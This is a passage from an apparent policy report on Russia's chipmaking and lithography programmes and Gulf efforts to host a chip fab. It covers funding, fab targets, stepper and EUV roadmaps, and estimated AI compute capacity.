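Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* (2024) reported a Russian government goal of 65 nm production by 2028. The government also aims for 28 nm by 2030, and its latest industry strategy, which runs to 2030, includes a move from 90 to 14 nm.

| Process | Official target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | 2028 | The only 65 nm line has closed |
| 28 nm | 2030 | Element plans a 55–40 nm fab that could later move to 28 nm |
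| 14 nm | 2030 | A draft strategy has construction of a fab ending by 2036 |

Element, the group that owns Mikron, considered for several years building a 65 nm fab for 300 mm wafers in Tatarstan, a region east of Moscow. www1.ru's *New 65nm chip factory almost appeared in Russia* (2025) reported that the project had stalled because nobody had found the tens of billions of roubles it needed. Six months later, Element again had a plan and a site in Tatarstan, this time for 55–40 nm chips with Chinese "technology donors", according to CNews' *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству чипов 55-40 нм* (2026). Even 90 billion roubles, the top of the "tens of billions" range, is only about $1.2 billion, roughly a ninth of the cost of the Dholera fab. Element's fab would therefore have to be small or rely heavily on cheap used tools, unless the estimate was far too low.

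Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced just over 250 billion roubles (about $3.3 billion) for the electronics industry from 2026 to 2028, according to Interfax's *Russian govt to allot over 250 bln rubles for electronic industry development* (2025). He said more than 300 billion roubles had gone into the industry over the previous three years. If the two figures cover the same kinds of spending, support is falling even before adjusting for inflation.

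### The trillion-rouble company

A much larger plan would bring Russia's main chipmakers into a United Microelectronics Company, known by its Russian initials OMK. Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, confirmed the company on 28 September 2026. He said the government would build it around Integrated Systems, a Sberbank subsidiary, and fund it partly from a new levy on electronics starting on 1 December. The state broadcaster's Vesti (2026) and the business newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported the announcement. Manturov had first opposed the idea, but came to think that separate companies could not manage investment on the scale required.

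The budget is less certain than the company. A strategy that Sberbank sent to the government for approval in September 2026 proposes investment of 1.101 trillion roubles (roughly $14–15 billion) by 2036. CNews obtained the document, and three sources confirmed that it was genuine (*Деньги, продукты, планы*, 2026). In early December CNews was still calling the strategy a draft, so the government has not yet committed the money.

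Frontier India's *Russia Bets $13 Billion on Chips* describes an earlier, more ambitious version of the plan, which would spend 1 trillion roubles by 2030, with 750 billion from the federal budget and 250 billion from Sberbank. The yearly amounts in iXBT's *Триллион рублей на чипы* (2026) add up to only 770 billion by 2030. The state would have to provide 261 billion of that in 2026 and 2027, slightly more than Mishustin's figure for the whole industry over three years. The levy would have to raise a lot to close the gap.

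Some money has already been invested, but it has changed who owns the existing fabs more than what they can make. Sberbank bought 41.9% of Element for 27 billion roubles in January 2026, while the state defence conglomerate Rostec kept a stake of almost the same size (Interfax, 2026). By September, the bank had added 16.5 billion roubles to the capital of the subsidiary that holds its Element shares (CNews, *Сбербанк добавил дополнительные 16 миллиардов в капитал владельца микроэлектронного холдинга «Элемент»*, 2026).

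Under the draft strategy, OMK would prepare a 14 nm process and a fab for 300 mm wafers from 2027 to 2029 and finish building the fab by 2036, according to CNews' *В России построят три новых микроэлектронных фабрики* (2026). Intel began selling 14 nm chips in 2014. NM-Tech is building a separate line for 300 mm wafers. According to iXBT, OMK's goals include capturing up to 65% of the Russian market for power electronics and up to 80% for "special" products, a common Russian term for military ones. Computing equipment is only a possible later step.

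Angstrem, which is due to join OMK, shows how much a failed fab can cost. It guaranteed an €815 million loan for the Angstrem-T project in 2008 and still owes the state development corporation VEB.RF 236.3 billion roubles, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026). That is almost as much as the federal government plans to spend on the electronics industry over three years, and about 58 times Angstrem's 2025 revenue of 4.1 billion roubles.

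Angstrem's profit from sales is a better measure of how well it runs its present lines than its old debt is. That profit fell from 846.2 million roubles in 2024 to 16.5 million in 2025. The company made a net loss of 206.8 million roubles, mostly because of a separate liability to Russia's deposit insurance agency. A court approved an 18-month rescue plan in February 2026, under which Angstrem will close unprofitable lines and sell assets.

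### Who would buy advanced wafers

A commercial fab for advanced chips would have very few customers in Russia. Saakyan and colleagues estimated demand in 2022 at about 30,000 wafers a month for chips at 90 nm and coarser, but under 1,000 for chips finer than 45 nm. Most advanced chips enter Russia inside finished phones, laptops and memory cards. The companies that buy those chips are abroad, so a Russian fab can't sell to them.

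Russia's demand for advanced wafers in 2022 was a thousand 200 mm wafers a month, equal in area to about 440 wafers of 300 mm. The smallest silicon fab that India will subsidise under Semicon 2.0 starts 40,000 300 mm wafers a month, so it could meet a month of that demand in about eight hours.

Later data show the same pattern. Computing and telecommunications accounted for 12% of Russian spending on chips in 2023, compared with 56% worldwide in 2022, according to SberCIB (2024), Sberbank's investment research arm. Memory made up 6% of Russian chip consumption and 23% of the world's. Russia bought about 0.64% of the world's chips by value.

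AI could raise Russia's demand for advanced wafers. Sberbank's budget shows that Russia now has a large buyer of computing, and one government order would exceed the 2022 estimate. By the earlier calculations, matching the memory bandwidth of 10,000 H100s with chips like Google's first TPU would take about 8,000 300 mm wafers, roughly one and a half times Russia's estimated need for advanced wafers in all of 2022. But such an order would fill a large fab's capacity for less than a week, and the fab would need other work for the rest of the year.

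### Military need

Russian chips may not need to make commercial sense, because the state already pays for some that do not. The Insider traced Russian chips to fighter jets, Iskander missiles and air-defence systems. It suggests that the arms industry prefers these outdated parts to better Chinese ones to preserve the few technologies in which Russia is independent. Large weapons have room for bulky circuit boards, so using an old node is only a small disadvantage.

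The OMK strategy also relies on military customers. Its best case assumes prices of up to 1.98 million roubles (about $26,000) for a 300 mm wafer on defence orders, against 700,000 roubles for a civilian one, according to CNews' *Россия заработает 2,56 триллиона на своих чипах* (2026). A fab that can charge its main customer almost three times the civilian price can survive with low yields and few other buyers. But the best case also requires the company's fabs to run at 90% of capacity, and Russian fabs ran at only about 30% in 2022.

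Military demand will probably keep Mikron and Angstrem open, but it gives less reason to expect Russian data-centre accelerators, since a missile's flight computer doesn't need one and the army's planners could use imported chips. Weapons that recognise targets are the most likely military use for Russian AI chips. The earlier scaling implies that a 33 mm² chip made at 90 nm would perform about 450 billion 8-bit operations a second on roughly 2 W, enough to run a small image-recognition model. A hundred 200 mm wafers would provide about 60,000 such chips at a 70% yield. Mikron could probably make that many if it can run its 90 nm process steadily, though a small imported chip would do the job better for as long as Russia can get one. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile, for example, is believed to contain more than 50 foreign components.

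### Russia and the five conditions

Russia's 2022 wafer production would theoretically yield 11,000 H100-equivalents a year, just over 1% of the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

Russia is better placed in packaging than in the rest of the supply chain. A line in Zelenograd that was due to open in February 2026 can package up to 100,000 chips a month, including types with thousands of contacts, according to www1.ru (2026). Technopolis Moscow's *A new assembly and testing complex* (2026) announced a second site with a capacity of up to 200,000. Neither announcement mentions stacking memory or connecting it to logic chips on an interposer. Russia has almost no memory production. NZPP Vostok, a plant in Novosibirsk, still makes 64-kilobit memory chips, and about a million of them would hold as much data as the memory of one first-generation TPU.

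Sanctions have already cut Russia off, so there is some evidence of how secure its inputs are. Its mature fabs can run on old machines, second-hand parts and imported materials, but they can't readily expand or move to a finer node. Planners do not seem to expect self-sufficiency soon. *Как планируют выстроить российскую микроэлектронную корпорацию* (CNews, 2026) describes a management plan under which OMK would order some of its chips from foreign fabs. If Element gets a 28 nm process from China, it will have a better fab but will depend on a new supplier.

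Of the countries with chip plans, Russia is probably the clearest case of legal freedom without capability. It has already suffered most of the penalties that the coalition could threaten, and no foreign licensor has a practical way to stop a Zelenograd fab from making military or AI chips. India's Dholera fab will have far better technology but much less of this freedom. However, coalition law still binds nearly every supplier Russia would like to buy from. TSMC, for example, stopped delivering Elbrus and Baikal processors.

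Russia's chip industry is also harder to observe than India's. Foreign toolmakers have no official service staff in its fabs, and SberCIB listed poor disclosure by the Element group as a risk to investors because the group did not reveal its current shareholders or full results for its divisions. Customs data, court filings and leaked strategies still give outsiders a fair idea of what the industry can do. Hidden output could currently add very little to Russia's AI computing, but the gaps in outsiders' knowledge would matter much more if Tatarstan had a working 28 nm fab.

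## Russia's programmes to build its own lithography machines

Russia's fabs print chips with old ASML machines that ASML does not service. If Russian engineers could build replacements, the fabs would depend less on second-hand parts, and finer machines might eventually let them make chips below 90 nm. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) builds fairly conventional machines for coarse nodes. Physicists in Nizhny Novgorod, east of Moscow, want to build an EUV machine that works on different principles from ASML's.

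### Resolution, overlay, field and throughput

The Rayleigh criterion introduced earlier gives the smallest feature a machine can print as k₁ × λ/NA. Printing 130 nm lines with 193 nm light is not very demanding, because a lens with an NA of 0.6 can do it at a k₁ of about 0.4, well above the physical minimum of 0.25.

Overlay is how closely each new layer lines up with the layer below. As a rough rule, the error should be no more than a quarter to a third of the smallest feature's size, or wires start to miss the contacts they need to touch.

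The field is the area the machine exposes before it moves the wafer. A stepper exposes the whole field in one flash. A scanner projects a narrow slit of light and sweeps it along the field, so it needs good optics only across the slit. The standard full field is 26 by 33 mm, which limits a die to roughly 850 mm².

Throughput is harder to interpret. Makers quote wafers per hour for a single pass, but a wafer returns to lithography for every patterned layer. A machine that handles w wafers an hour, works for a share u of the h hours in a month and prints n layers on each wafer can complete

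w × h × u / n

wafers a month.

### The 350 nm stepper

ZNTC developed its first machine with Planar, a Belarusian company that made lithography equipment in Soviet times. The machine prints 350 nm features on wafers up to 200 mm across, with a field of 22 by 22 mm, according to iXBT. It uses a solid-state laser, which should give more power for less electricity than the mercury lamp that such machines normally use. The stepper handles up to 63 wafers an hour at 150 mm and 43 at 200 mm.

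One machine could complete about 1,200 of the larger wafers a month if it ran 80% of the time and printed 20 layers per wafer. Seven machines could match the 8,000 wafers a month that Russian fabs were making in 2022, but only for chips simple enough to make at 350 nm.

The basic version costs 392 million roubles (about $5 million) before tax, and a version with extended service and an additional five-year warranty costs 561 million. Comparable foreign machines cost 40–60% more, according to iXBT. ZNTC needs about 18 months to build each of its machines after the customer pays half the price.

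www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* reported that ZNTC had put the stepper on sale by April 2026. The first production machine is due to reach its buyer in December 2026. CNews' *Раскрыт покупатель первого российского серийного литографа. Поставка до конца 2026 года* (2026) identifies the buyer as Mapper, a Moscow company belonging to the state defence conglomerate Rostec. A second machine will go to a company in the Element group, which also owns Mikron.

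Mapper is an undemanding first customer. It makes tiny mechanical sensors in silicon on 100 mm wafers, and can process at most 5,000 wafers a year. Even at the speed quoted for larger 150 mm wafers, the stepper could print one layer on all 5,000 in about 80 hours, and ten layers in less than a tenth of the year. CNews reports that Mapper is part of a project to mass-produce infrared sensors for drones and thermal imagers, so the work does have military value. But the delivery will not show whether the machine can run around the clock in a chip fab, and Element's machine may be a better test of that.

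### The 130 nm prototype

ZNTC's next machine, also a joint project with Planar, is much closer to what Russian fabs need, because Mikron makes most of its chips at 180 nm. The Ministry of Industry and Trade signed a contract for it in December 2021, worth 5.55 billion roubles (about $73 million) and running to the end of 2026. The machine is a stepper for wafers up to 200 mm across and uses a 193 nm excimer laser that ZNTC developed for it.

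The third stage of the work was due by 31 March 2026, and ZNTC and the ministry signed it off on 7 August. By then ZNTC had built two prototype lasers, masks, test structures and a stand for measuring lenses, and had tested the basic printing processes. CNews described the stepper at that point as only a prototype.

On 28 September Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, said Russia and Belarus had made a prototype of the machine, according to Dexter (2026), in *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов*. The same day Anton Alikhanov, the industry minister, said development was "nearing completion", with acceptance tests to begin in the autumn and finish by the end of the year (РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026)). The statements can both be true, because a prototype can exist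 for a long time before it passes its tests.

The ministry later demanded a penalty of 138.97 million roubles for the delay. ZNTC's chief executive, Anatoly Kovalev, told CNews that foreign suppliers had held up the work after the European Union sanctioned the company. He still expected to finish the whole project on time. His explanation suggests that the machine still needs some imported parts, although it is meant to replace imports. The ministry's documents list NM-Tech's plant as the site for tuning a prototype laser and ZNTC's site for tuning the stepper, so combining the two may be one of the remaining tasks.

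The laser may prove more useful than the rest of the machine. Alikhanov said only the United States and Japan make lasers of this class, though China's Beijing RSLaser also makes them. Still, few companies can, and lasers are among the parts that wear out in imported lithography machines. With some adaptation, the Russian laser might keep Mikron's older 193 nm equipment working. It would also suit a finer 90 nm machine, which would use the same light and mainly need a better lens. The government has written a specification for a 90 nm scanner, and Alikhanov said it was choosing a contractor.

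ZNTC plans to deliver production versions of the 130 nm stepper from 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, considers volume production unlikely before 2029 and puts the machine 25 years behind modern equipment. His date seems more realistic. If a 130 nm stepper also takes 18 months to build, a fab that ordered one in January 2027 would receive it in mid-2028 and then have to install it and adapt its processes.

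Building its own lithography machines would do little directly for Russia's AI capacity. By the scaling used earlier for old nodes, a 130 nm wafer holds about half as many arithmetic circuits as a 90 nm wafer, even before allowing for their slower speed. All of Russia's 2022 wafer output would provide about 5,000 H100-equivalents a year in raw operations. The benefit would be a more secure supply of equipment, since a fab that used Russian steppers could replace one that broke.

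### Writing with electrons

ZNTC has also built prototypes of a machine that draws patterns with a beam of electrons. CNews learned of the prototypes from a tender to transport them. In July, Dexter reported in *Россия создала собственный литограф, он позволяет выпускать 150-нанометровые чипы* (2026) that two were going through about four months of tests.

An electron beam can draw very fine lines without a mask, but it draws them one spot at a time. The writing time for a layer is

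t = D × A × f / I

where D is the electric charge the resist needs per unit area, A is the wafer's area, f is the share of it to be exposed and I is the beam current. With plausible values of 50 microcoulombs per square centimetre, half of a 200 mm wafer exposed and a current of 100 nanoamperes, one layer takes about 22 hours. ZNTC's 350 nm stepper would print more than 900 wafers in that time.

Electron beams are therefore useful for prototypes, small batches of specialised chips and, above all, masks. A fab can use one mask for thousands of wafers, so it matters little if the mask takes a day to write. Lithography lenses commonly shrink the mask's pattern fourfold, so a 130 nm line on the chip is 520 nm wide on the mask, which a machine with 150 nm resolution can easily write. Manturov said a new centre in Zelenograd would make masks for finer nodes, down to 28 nm. Those masks need much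 smaller correction shapes and more accurate placement, so ZNTC's present machine probably won't be enough.

Using many beams in parallel could make direct writing faster. *В России разработали многолучевой литограф, который в 3000 раз быстрее обычного* (Dexter, 2026) reports a Russian design with a claimed 3,000-fold speed-up and a possible first prototype by 2030. If the whole gain applied to the example above, a layer would take under half a minute. But electrons repel one another, so beams with more total current are harder to keep sharp. The Dutch company Mapper Lithography, which founded ZNTC's first customer in 2012, spent years on a multi-beam machine and went bankrupt in 2018.

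| Machine | Prototype | Tests | Delivery to a customer | Volume use in a chip fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm stepper | Built | Machine on sale by April 2026 | First due in December 2026 | None yet |
| 130 nm stepper | Built | Acceptance tests due to end in December 2026 | Planned from 2027 | Unlikely before 2029, according to Shilov |
| 150 nm electron-beam machine | Two built | Under way in July 2026 | No date announced | Too slow |
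| 90 nm scanner | Specification only | None | No date announced | None |

### EUV at 11.2 nm

The more ambitious programme belongs to the Institute for Physics of Microstructures, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Its deputy director, Nikolai Chkhalo, worked with ASML and the German optics company Zeiss on EUV from the mid-1990s until 2014. Chkhalo (2024) argues in *Новая концепция развития высокопроизводительной рентгеновской литографии* that Russia would fail if it tried to copy ASML's machine. He writes that ASML succeeded by combining the best components from around the world, which a single country is unlikely to repeat. He also thinks the Russian market is too small to justify the cost.

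ASML's light source fires a 21.5 kW carbon dioxide laser at droplets of molten tin, turning the tin into plasma that emits light at 13.5 nm. The source puts almost a kilogram of tin a day into the machine, and a film of tin only nanometres thick would ruin the mirrors. ASML uses hydrogen to carry the tin away, but according to Chkhalo the first mirror, the collector, still needs replacing about every two weeks. Only about 1.2% of the laser's power leaves the source as usable EUV light, and the whole installation draws more than a megawatt.

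Chkhalo proposes using 11.2 nm light from xenon plasma instead. Xenon is an inert gas, so it cannot coat the mirrors, and a simple nozzle can supply it, without a precisely timed droplet generator. A compact 3.6 kW solid-state laser would heat the xenon. The mirrors would have alternating thin layers of ruthenium and beryllium, whereas ASML's use molybdenum and silicon.

The shorter wavelength is an advantage because it allows a lower NA. At 11.2 nm, an NA of 0.27 gives almost the same λ/NA as ASML's machine, so both should print 13 nm lines. Optics with a lower NA can be smaller, and Chkhalo expects the most difficult departures from a spherical mirror shape to shrink by a factor of four to nine.

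Small differences in reflectivity also add up. The institute has measured 72.2% for its best ruthenium–beryllium mirrors (at 11.4 nm), against a record of 70.15% for molybdenum and silicon. After 12 reflections the gain is

(72.2 / 70.15)¹² ≈ 1.4,

so about 40% more light reaches the wafer. Beryllium is toxic and European rules restrict work with it, but the institute has a special laboratory for it.

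Changing the wavelength also has drawbacks. Chkhalo, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Problems and Prospects of Development of X-Ray Lithography*, explain that the industry chose 13.5 nm because good mirrors existed for it and highly charged tin ions emit most strongly there. The industry then developed resists, masks and inspection equipment for that wavelength, and a machine at 11.2 nm needs its own version of nearly all of them.

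### How many wafers the xenon machine could print

Chkhalo expects the finished machine to print 60 wafers (300 mm) an hour, compared with 160 for ASML's. His assumptions lead to that figure. The light reaching the resist is proportional to the laser's power, the share of that power converted to EUV light, and the share of that light that remains after the mirrors and protective barriers.

| | ASML at 13.5 nm | Russian proposal at 11.2 nm |
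|---|---|---|
| Laser power | 21.5 kW | 3.6 kW |
| Laser energy converted to EUV light | 6% | 3% assumed |
| Collector reflectivity | 41% | 65% |
| Transmission through protective gas | 57% | 80% |
| Reflectivity of each of the ten other mirrors | 69% | 72% |
| Mask reflectivity | 66% | 70% |
| Relative absorption in the resist | 1 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the entries in each column gives the Russian machine about 36% of ASML's exposure speed, or 58 wafers an hour. However, several of the Russian entries are hoped-for or calculated values. The best suitable laser at the neighbouring Institute of Applied Physics had reached only about 1 kW. Chkhalo calculated the gain in the resist for silicon-based materials that his team had not yet developed for this use.

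The xenon source is the most important uncertainty. Chkhalo reports measured conversion efficiencies of 2–4%, and says theory allows 7.5%. But his own team used a much lower figure a year earlier. Chkhalo, Durov and colleagues (2023), in *On the Prospects of Lithography*, took 1.0% for xenon and 5.4% for tin, after correcting for the narrow band of light that the mirrors reflect. With 11 mirrors, their comparison was

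xenon: 1.0 × 0.722¹¹ ≈ 0.028
tin: 5.4 × 0.7015¹¹ ≈ 0.109.

On those numbers, xenon gives a quarter of tin's output for the same laser power, while the 2024 paper's assumptions imply about twice tin's output. Part of the change is reasonable, since the earlier comparison ignored the light ASML loses in keeping tin away from its mirrors. The rest depends on tripling xenon's efficiency. With a 1 kW laser and 1% conversion, Chkhalo's 60 wafers an hour would fall to between five and six.

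The mirrors may also need more work than the paper implies. Chkhalo reports that his team can shape them to within 0.6–0.8 nm of the ideal surface, on average, and says this meets the usual standard for sharp images, an error of one-fourteenth of a wavelength. That standard applies to the light after it has passed through the whole objective, the set of mirrors that projects the pattern onto the wafer. Reflection doubles a surface error, and independent errors on N mirrors add up in proportion to √N. For six mirrors, each surface would need to be accurate to about

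11.2 / (14 × 2 × √6) ≈ 0.16 nm,

or four to five times better than the figure he gives. For two mirrors the requirement is a gentler 0.28 nm.

Other parts are further behind. The institute's microscope for finding mask defects works at 13.8 nm, and its camera limits its resolution to 140 nm. A lithography machine also needs a stage that floats without contact and positions the wafer to within a few nanometres, for which Chkhalo claims only "some competencies". His team built Russia's first EUV test stand, at 13.5 nm, more than a decade ago, so it has experience of combining these parts on a small scale. Lee and Kuo, in *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development*, see no evidence that Russia can mass-produce the mirrors or high-power light sources.

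### The roadmap to 2037

In September 2025 the computer scientist Dmitrii Kuznetsov posted the institute's roadmap on X. Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* describes the roadmap's three machines, each with more mirrors in its objective than the last.

| Period | Node | Mirrors in objective | Overlay | Exposure field | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
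| 2026–2028 | 40 nm | 2 | 10 nm | up to 3 × 3 mm | more than 5 |
| 2029–2032 | 28 nm, possibly 14 nm | 4 | 5 nm | 26 × 0.5 mm | more than 50 |
| 2033–2036 | below 10 nm | 6 | 2 nm | up to 26 × 2 mm | more than 100 |

The small fields of the second and third machines are presumably slits. A scanner can expose a standard field by sweeping a slit 26 mm wide along the wafer. The first machine's 3 by 3 mm field, however, is a real limit.

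Starting with two mirrors is sensible, because each added mirror loses more than a quarter of the light and makes alignment harder. The final target looks less consistent with the original idea of simplifying the optics. Tom's Hardware gives the finest intended resolution as 9 nm, which would require an NA of about 0.39 at the k₁ implied by Chkhalo's 2024 design (about 0.31). That is higher than the 0.33 of ASML's standard EUV machine, so much of the promised simplification would be lost. The throughput target has also risen, from more than 60 wafers an hour in the 2024 paper to more than 100.

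### Printing an accelerator 3 mm at a time

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Ignoring the edges, the number of exposures needed to cover it once is

standard field: 70,700 / (26 × 33) ≈ 82
first Russian EUV machine: 70,700 / (3 × 3) ≈ 7,850.

To process five wafers an hour, the Russian machine would have to make 11 exposures a second, moving the wafer and stopping it precisely each time. ASML's machine makes about four a second at 160 wafers an hour. The Russian target is more plausible for smaller wafers, since a 200 mm wafer would need about 3,500 exposures, or roughly five a second. Tom's Hardware doesn't give a wafer size for the target.

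An 800 mm² accelerator die measuring 25 by 32 mm fits inside one standard field. With the small field, the fab would have to stitch together a 9 by 11 grid of 99 exposures for every EUV layer, with 178 seams between neighbours. Wires would have to cross those seams on many layers, and one bad join could spoil the die. An error of 10 nm is a quarter of the width of a 40 nm line, so a wire could still connect, but a transistor on a seam might behave differently from the rest. Designers would have to keep transistors away from the seams and leave spare space around them.

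The fab could avoid stitching by making chips no larger than 9 mm². Such a chip would be useless for a data centre but good enough for a drone. If transistor density rises with the inverse square of the nominal node size, 9 mm² at 40 nm holds as many transistors as 46 mm² at 90 nm. That is more than the 33 mm² estimated earlier for a chip that could run a small image-recognition model. The first EUV machine might therefore have a military use even if it never made an accelerator. It would still have to compete with imported chips that do the same job for a few dollars.

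### The 7 nm machine promised for 2028

The roadmap replaced a faster plan. In 2022 the Institute of Applied Physics, which works with Chkhalo's institute, promised a machine for 7 nm chips by 2028. Tom's Hardware reported that a working early version was due by 2024 and one ready for mass production by 2026.

Both dates have slipped. Chkhalo's 2024 paper still lists an experimental machine as a goal of the first stage and gives no dates for any stage. The 2025 roadmap schedules only a 40 nm machine by 2028 and puts chips below 10 nm in 2033–2036. In three years, the target for the machine with the finest resolution slipped by five to eight years. The new dates are more believable, but they still require the institute to move from laboratory parts to a production scanner in under a decade. ASML had suppliers from many countries and, as Chkhalo pointed out, still took almost 20 years.

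Russia has also considered other X-ray machines. In 2022 the Russian industry ministry funded research at the Moscow Institute of Electronic Technology on an X-ray machine that would form the pattern with an array of tiny moving mirrors instead of a mask. It could use either a plasma source or a synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons give off intense X-rays as magnets bend their path. A synchrotron is a clean light source, but it fills a building. Chkhalo notes that researchers use synchrotrons in the United States and Japan to study lithography. A machine without masks would save their cost but would have to handle enormous amounts of data. With square pixels 28 nm wide, exposing one layer of a 300 mm wafer in an hour means setting about 25 billion pixels a second. The research has not led to a machine that a fab can buy.

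### Whether Russia needs high throughput

Chkhalo's case for a simpler machine depends partly on his 2022 claim that "in Russia, no one needs such high productivity". He is right about current demand. Russia's estimated need for advanced chips in 2022 was at most about 440 wafers of 300 mm a month. If each wafer has 20 EUV layers and the machine works 70% of the time, at 60 wafers an hour it could complete about 1,500 wafers a month, more than three times that demand.

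His argument also holds up well for AI. The same machine could complete about 18,000 wafers a year. With 63 H100-sized dies per wafer and a 50% yield, that makes roughly 580,000 accelerators. At the 12% yield calculated earlier for a large die on a line with many defects, it still makes about 140,000. If Russia had such a machine working and a process to go with it, slow printing would not prevent it from building a large AI cluster.

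Cost is a stronger objection. Chkhalo writes that a set of masks can cost $10 million or more, and that the price of a chip can vary by five orders of magnitude depending on how many are made. If Russian customers split their 5,300 advanced wafers a year among 20 designs, masks alone would cost about $38,000 a wafer. The planned United Microelectronics Company hopes to charge its defence customers about $26,000 for a finished wafer. A single accelerator design made in bulk would largely avoid this problem, because its masks would serve thousands of wafers. For Russia's many low-volume military chips, an old node or a maskless machine makes more sense.

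Low throughput would also slow improvements in yield, because a fab with one machine running at five wafers an hour can process few test wafers. Production would stop whenever that machine broke. By the end of 2023, ASML's customers could spread such problems across about 180 EUV machines. A Russian fab would be the first to use an 11.2 nm machine, so it could not hire anyone who had run one before.

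Equipping the rest of the fab may be a larger obstacle than lithography. When the Institute of Applied Physics announced its 7 nm plan, Tom's Hardware noted that a Russian fab with its own lithography machine would still lack a few hundred other tools, including etching, deposition and inspection machines. ZNTC is working on an inspection tool that can find defects as small as 45 nm and on a line for coating and developing photoresist on 200 mm wafers, www1.ru reports. The laboratory that built the first Soviet atomic bomb has received almost a billion roubles (about $13 million) for other chipmaking equipment. Manturov said that in three years Russia had also begun making about 60 critical materials for microelectronics. These efforts could help keep the 180 and 90 nm fabs running, and some would be useful much sooner than an EUV machine. But ZNTC's inspection tool would miss many of the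 defects that ruin chips made on processes below 10 nm.

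## Gulf plans to pay for a chip factory

The Gulf states have far more to spend than Russia's chip planners and can still buy from ASML and other toolmakers. Abu Dhabi, the richest of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has owned most of a major chipmaker since 2009, but the Gulf still has no large silicon fab.

### Abu Dhabi's chipmaker

The Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC), an Abu Dhabi state investor, set up the chipmaker GlobalFoundries with the American chip designer AMD, which contributed its fabs. ATIC belonged to Mubadala, now one of Abu Dhabi's main sovereign wealth funds. Mubadala also wanted a fab in Abu Dhabi and committed $10 billion. Its chief operating officer promised the first fab within four years, according to MEED, a Middle East business publication.

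The plan got as far as choosing a site and a contractor. In June 2010 ATIC and GlobalFoundries chose land near Abu Dhabi's airport for a fab that was to open by 2015, according to The National's *Chip maker delays plan for factory in capital*. The fab was to cost $6 billion, and the German engineering firm M+W won the contract to design and build it, MEED reported. In late 2011 ATIC postponed construction. Its chief executive blamed the volatile world economy, and analysts pointed to weak demand for personal computers. A new GlobalFoundries fab in New York state, on which ATIC had spent over $4 billion, also took priority.

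GlobalFoundries never built the Abu Dhabi fab and kept investing elsewhere. It planned to spend about $3 billion in 2012, but only a small part of that on planning for Abu Dhabi (The National, *Globalfoundries' $3 billion plan to feed appetite for chips*). In 2014 ATIC planned to put another $9–10 billion into the New York fab (UAE Embassy, *Abu Dhabi-based ATIC plans expansion of New York semiconductor plant*, 2014). GlobalFoundries later chose Singapore for a $4 billion plant (Khan, *Mubadala's Globalfoundries to build $4bn Singapore chip plant*). These decisions made sense for an investor because a new fab next to an old one can share its engineers and suppliers. A fab in Abu Dhabi would have had neither, so the government would have had to accept a lower return.

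Abu Dhabi's ownership did not keep GlobalFoundries at the leading edge either. The company licensed Samsung's 14 nm process after its own efforts failed, according to Overclock3D's *Globalfoundries halts 7nm developments*. It then developed a 7 nm process and installed at least one EUV machine. In late 2017 executives expected at least limited 7 nm production by the end of 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries, one of only four companies still trying to reach 7 nm, gave up because it didn't expect to make money there. It explained that "fewer customers can afford the transition".

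GlobalFoundries now makes power, radio and data-routing chips in the United States, Germany and Singapore, according to EnterpriseAM. Mubadala owned 81% of the company at the end of 2025 and can nominate most of its board, according to gfs-research's *Mubadala* (2026), which draws on the company's annual report. Mubadala sold about $1.8 billion of GlobalFoundries shares in May 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares* (2026)). Its stake is now about 73%, according to Circuit's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries secures $300M U.S. funding for AI chip technology*.

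GlobalFoundries is also becoming more closely tied to the United States. In October 2026, Japan agreed to put up to $21 billion into two more fabs in New York. GlobalFoundries will run them for a fee, but the US government and Japanese interests will own them (Dina (2026), *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*). The title suggests that the US government is also increasing its stake in GlobalFoundries itself. The same month, GlobalFoundries agreed to a $2 billion deal to supply TSMC with silicon interposers, with large-scale production starting in 2028 (Combs (2026), *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement*). An Emirati-controlled company will make a part that AI accelerators need, but the deal does not give the UAE any chips.

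Because Mubadala owns a majority of GlobalFoundries, Abu Dhabi could press the company to build a fab there, an option India lacked. Each of the new fabs in New York will cost about $10 billion and make about 900,000 wafers a year. Suppose GlobalFoundries built a fab that size in Abu Dhabi with a 28 nm process and used a tenth of the wafers for chips like Google's first TPU. At a 40% yield, it would make about 65,000 H100-equivalents a year, measured by memory bandwidth. But American export law covers GlobalFoundries' American technology, and neither the company nor Mubadala has announced such a plan.

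### The talks with TSMC and Samsung

The UAE turned to other companies for leading-edge chips. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives from TSMC and Samsung had visited the country to discuss building fabs there. According to Dey and Mishra's Reuters summary, *TSMC, Samsung consider building chip factories in UAE, WSJ reports*, the projects could be worth more than $100 billion, with funding from the UAE and a central role for Mubadala. TSMC replied that it had "no new investment plans to disclose at this time", and Samsung declined to comment.

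TSMC's talks began under Joe Biden, whose officials floated strict conditions, including American control, Notebookcheck reported. The talks faded, then resumed under Donald Trump. By June 2025 TSMC had met several times with Trump's Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, according to Taipei Times' *TSMC evaluates advanced fab in UAE* (2025). They discussed a complex of six fabs like the one TSMC is building in Arizona. Construction was probably at least several years away and would need Washington's approval.

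On 3 June 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company had no plans for a fab in the region because it had no customers there (Wu 2025, *TSMC flags delays in Japan after 'warm' talks with Trump*). The Gulf's huge orders for accelerators do not really give TSMC customers there, because TSMC's customers are chip designers such as Nvidia. TSMC can make Nvidia's chips elsewhere before Nvidia sells them to Abu Dhabi.

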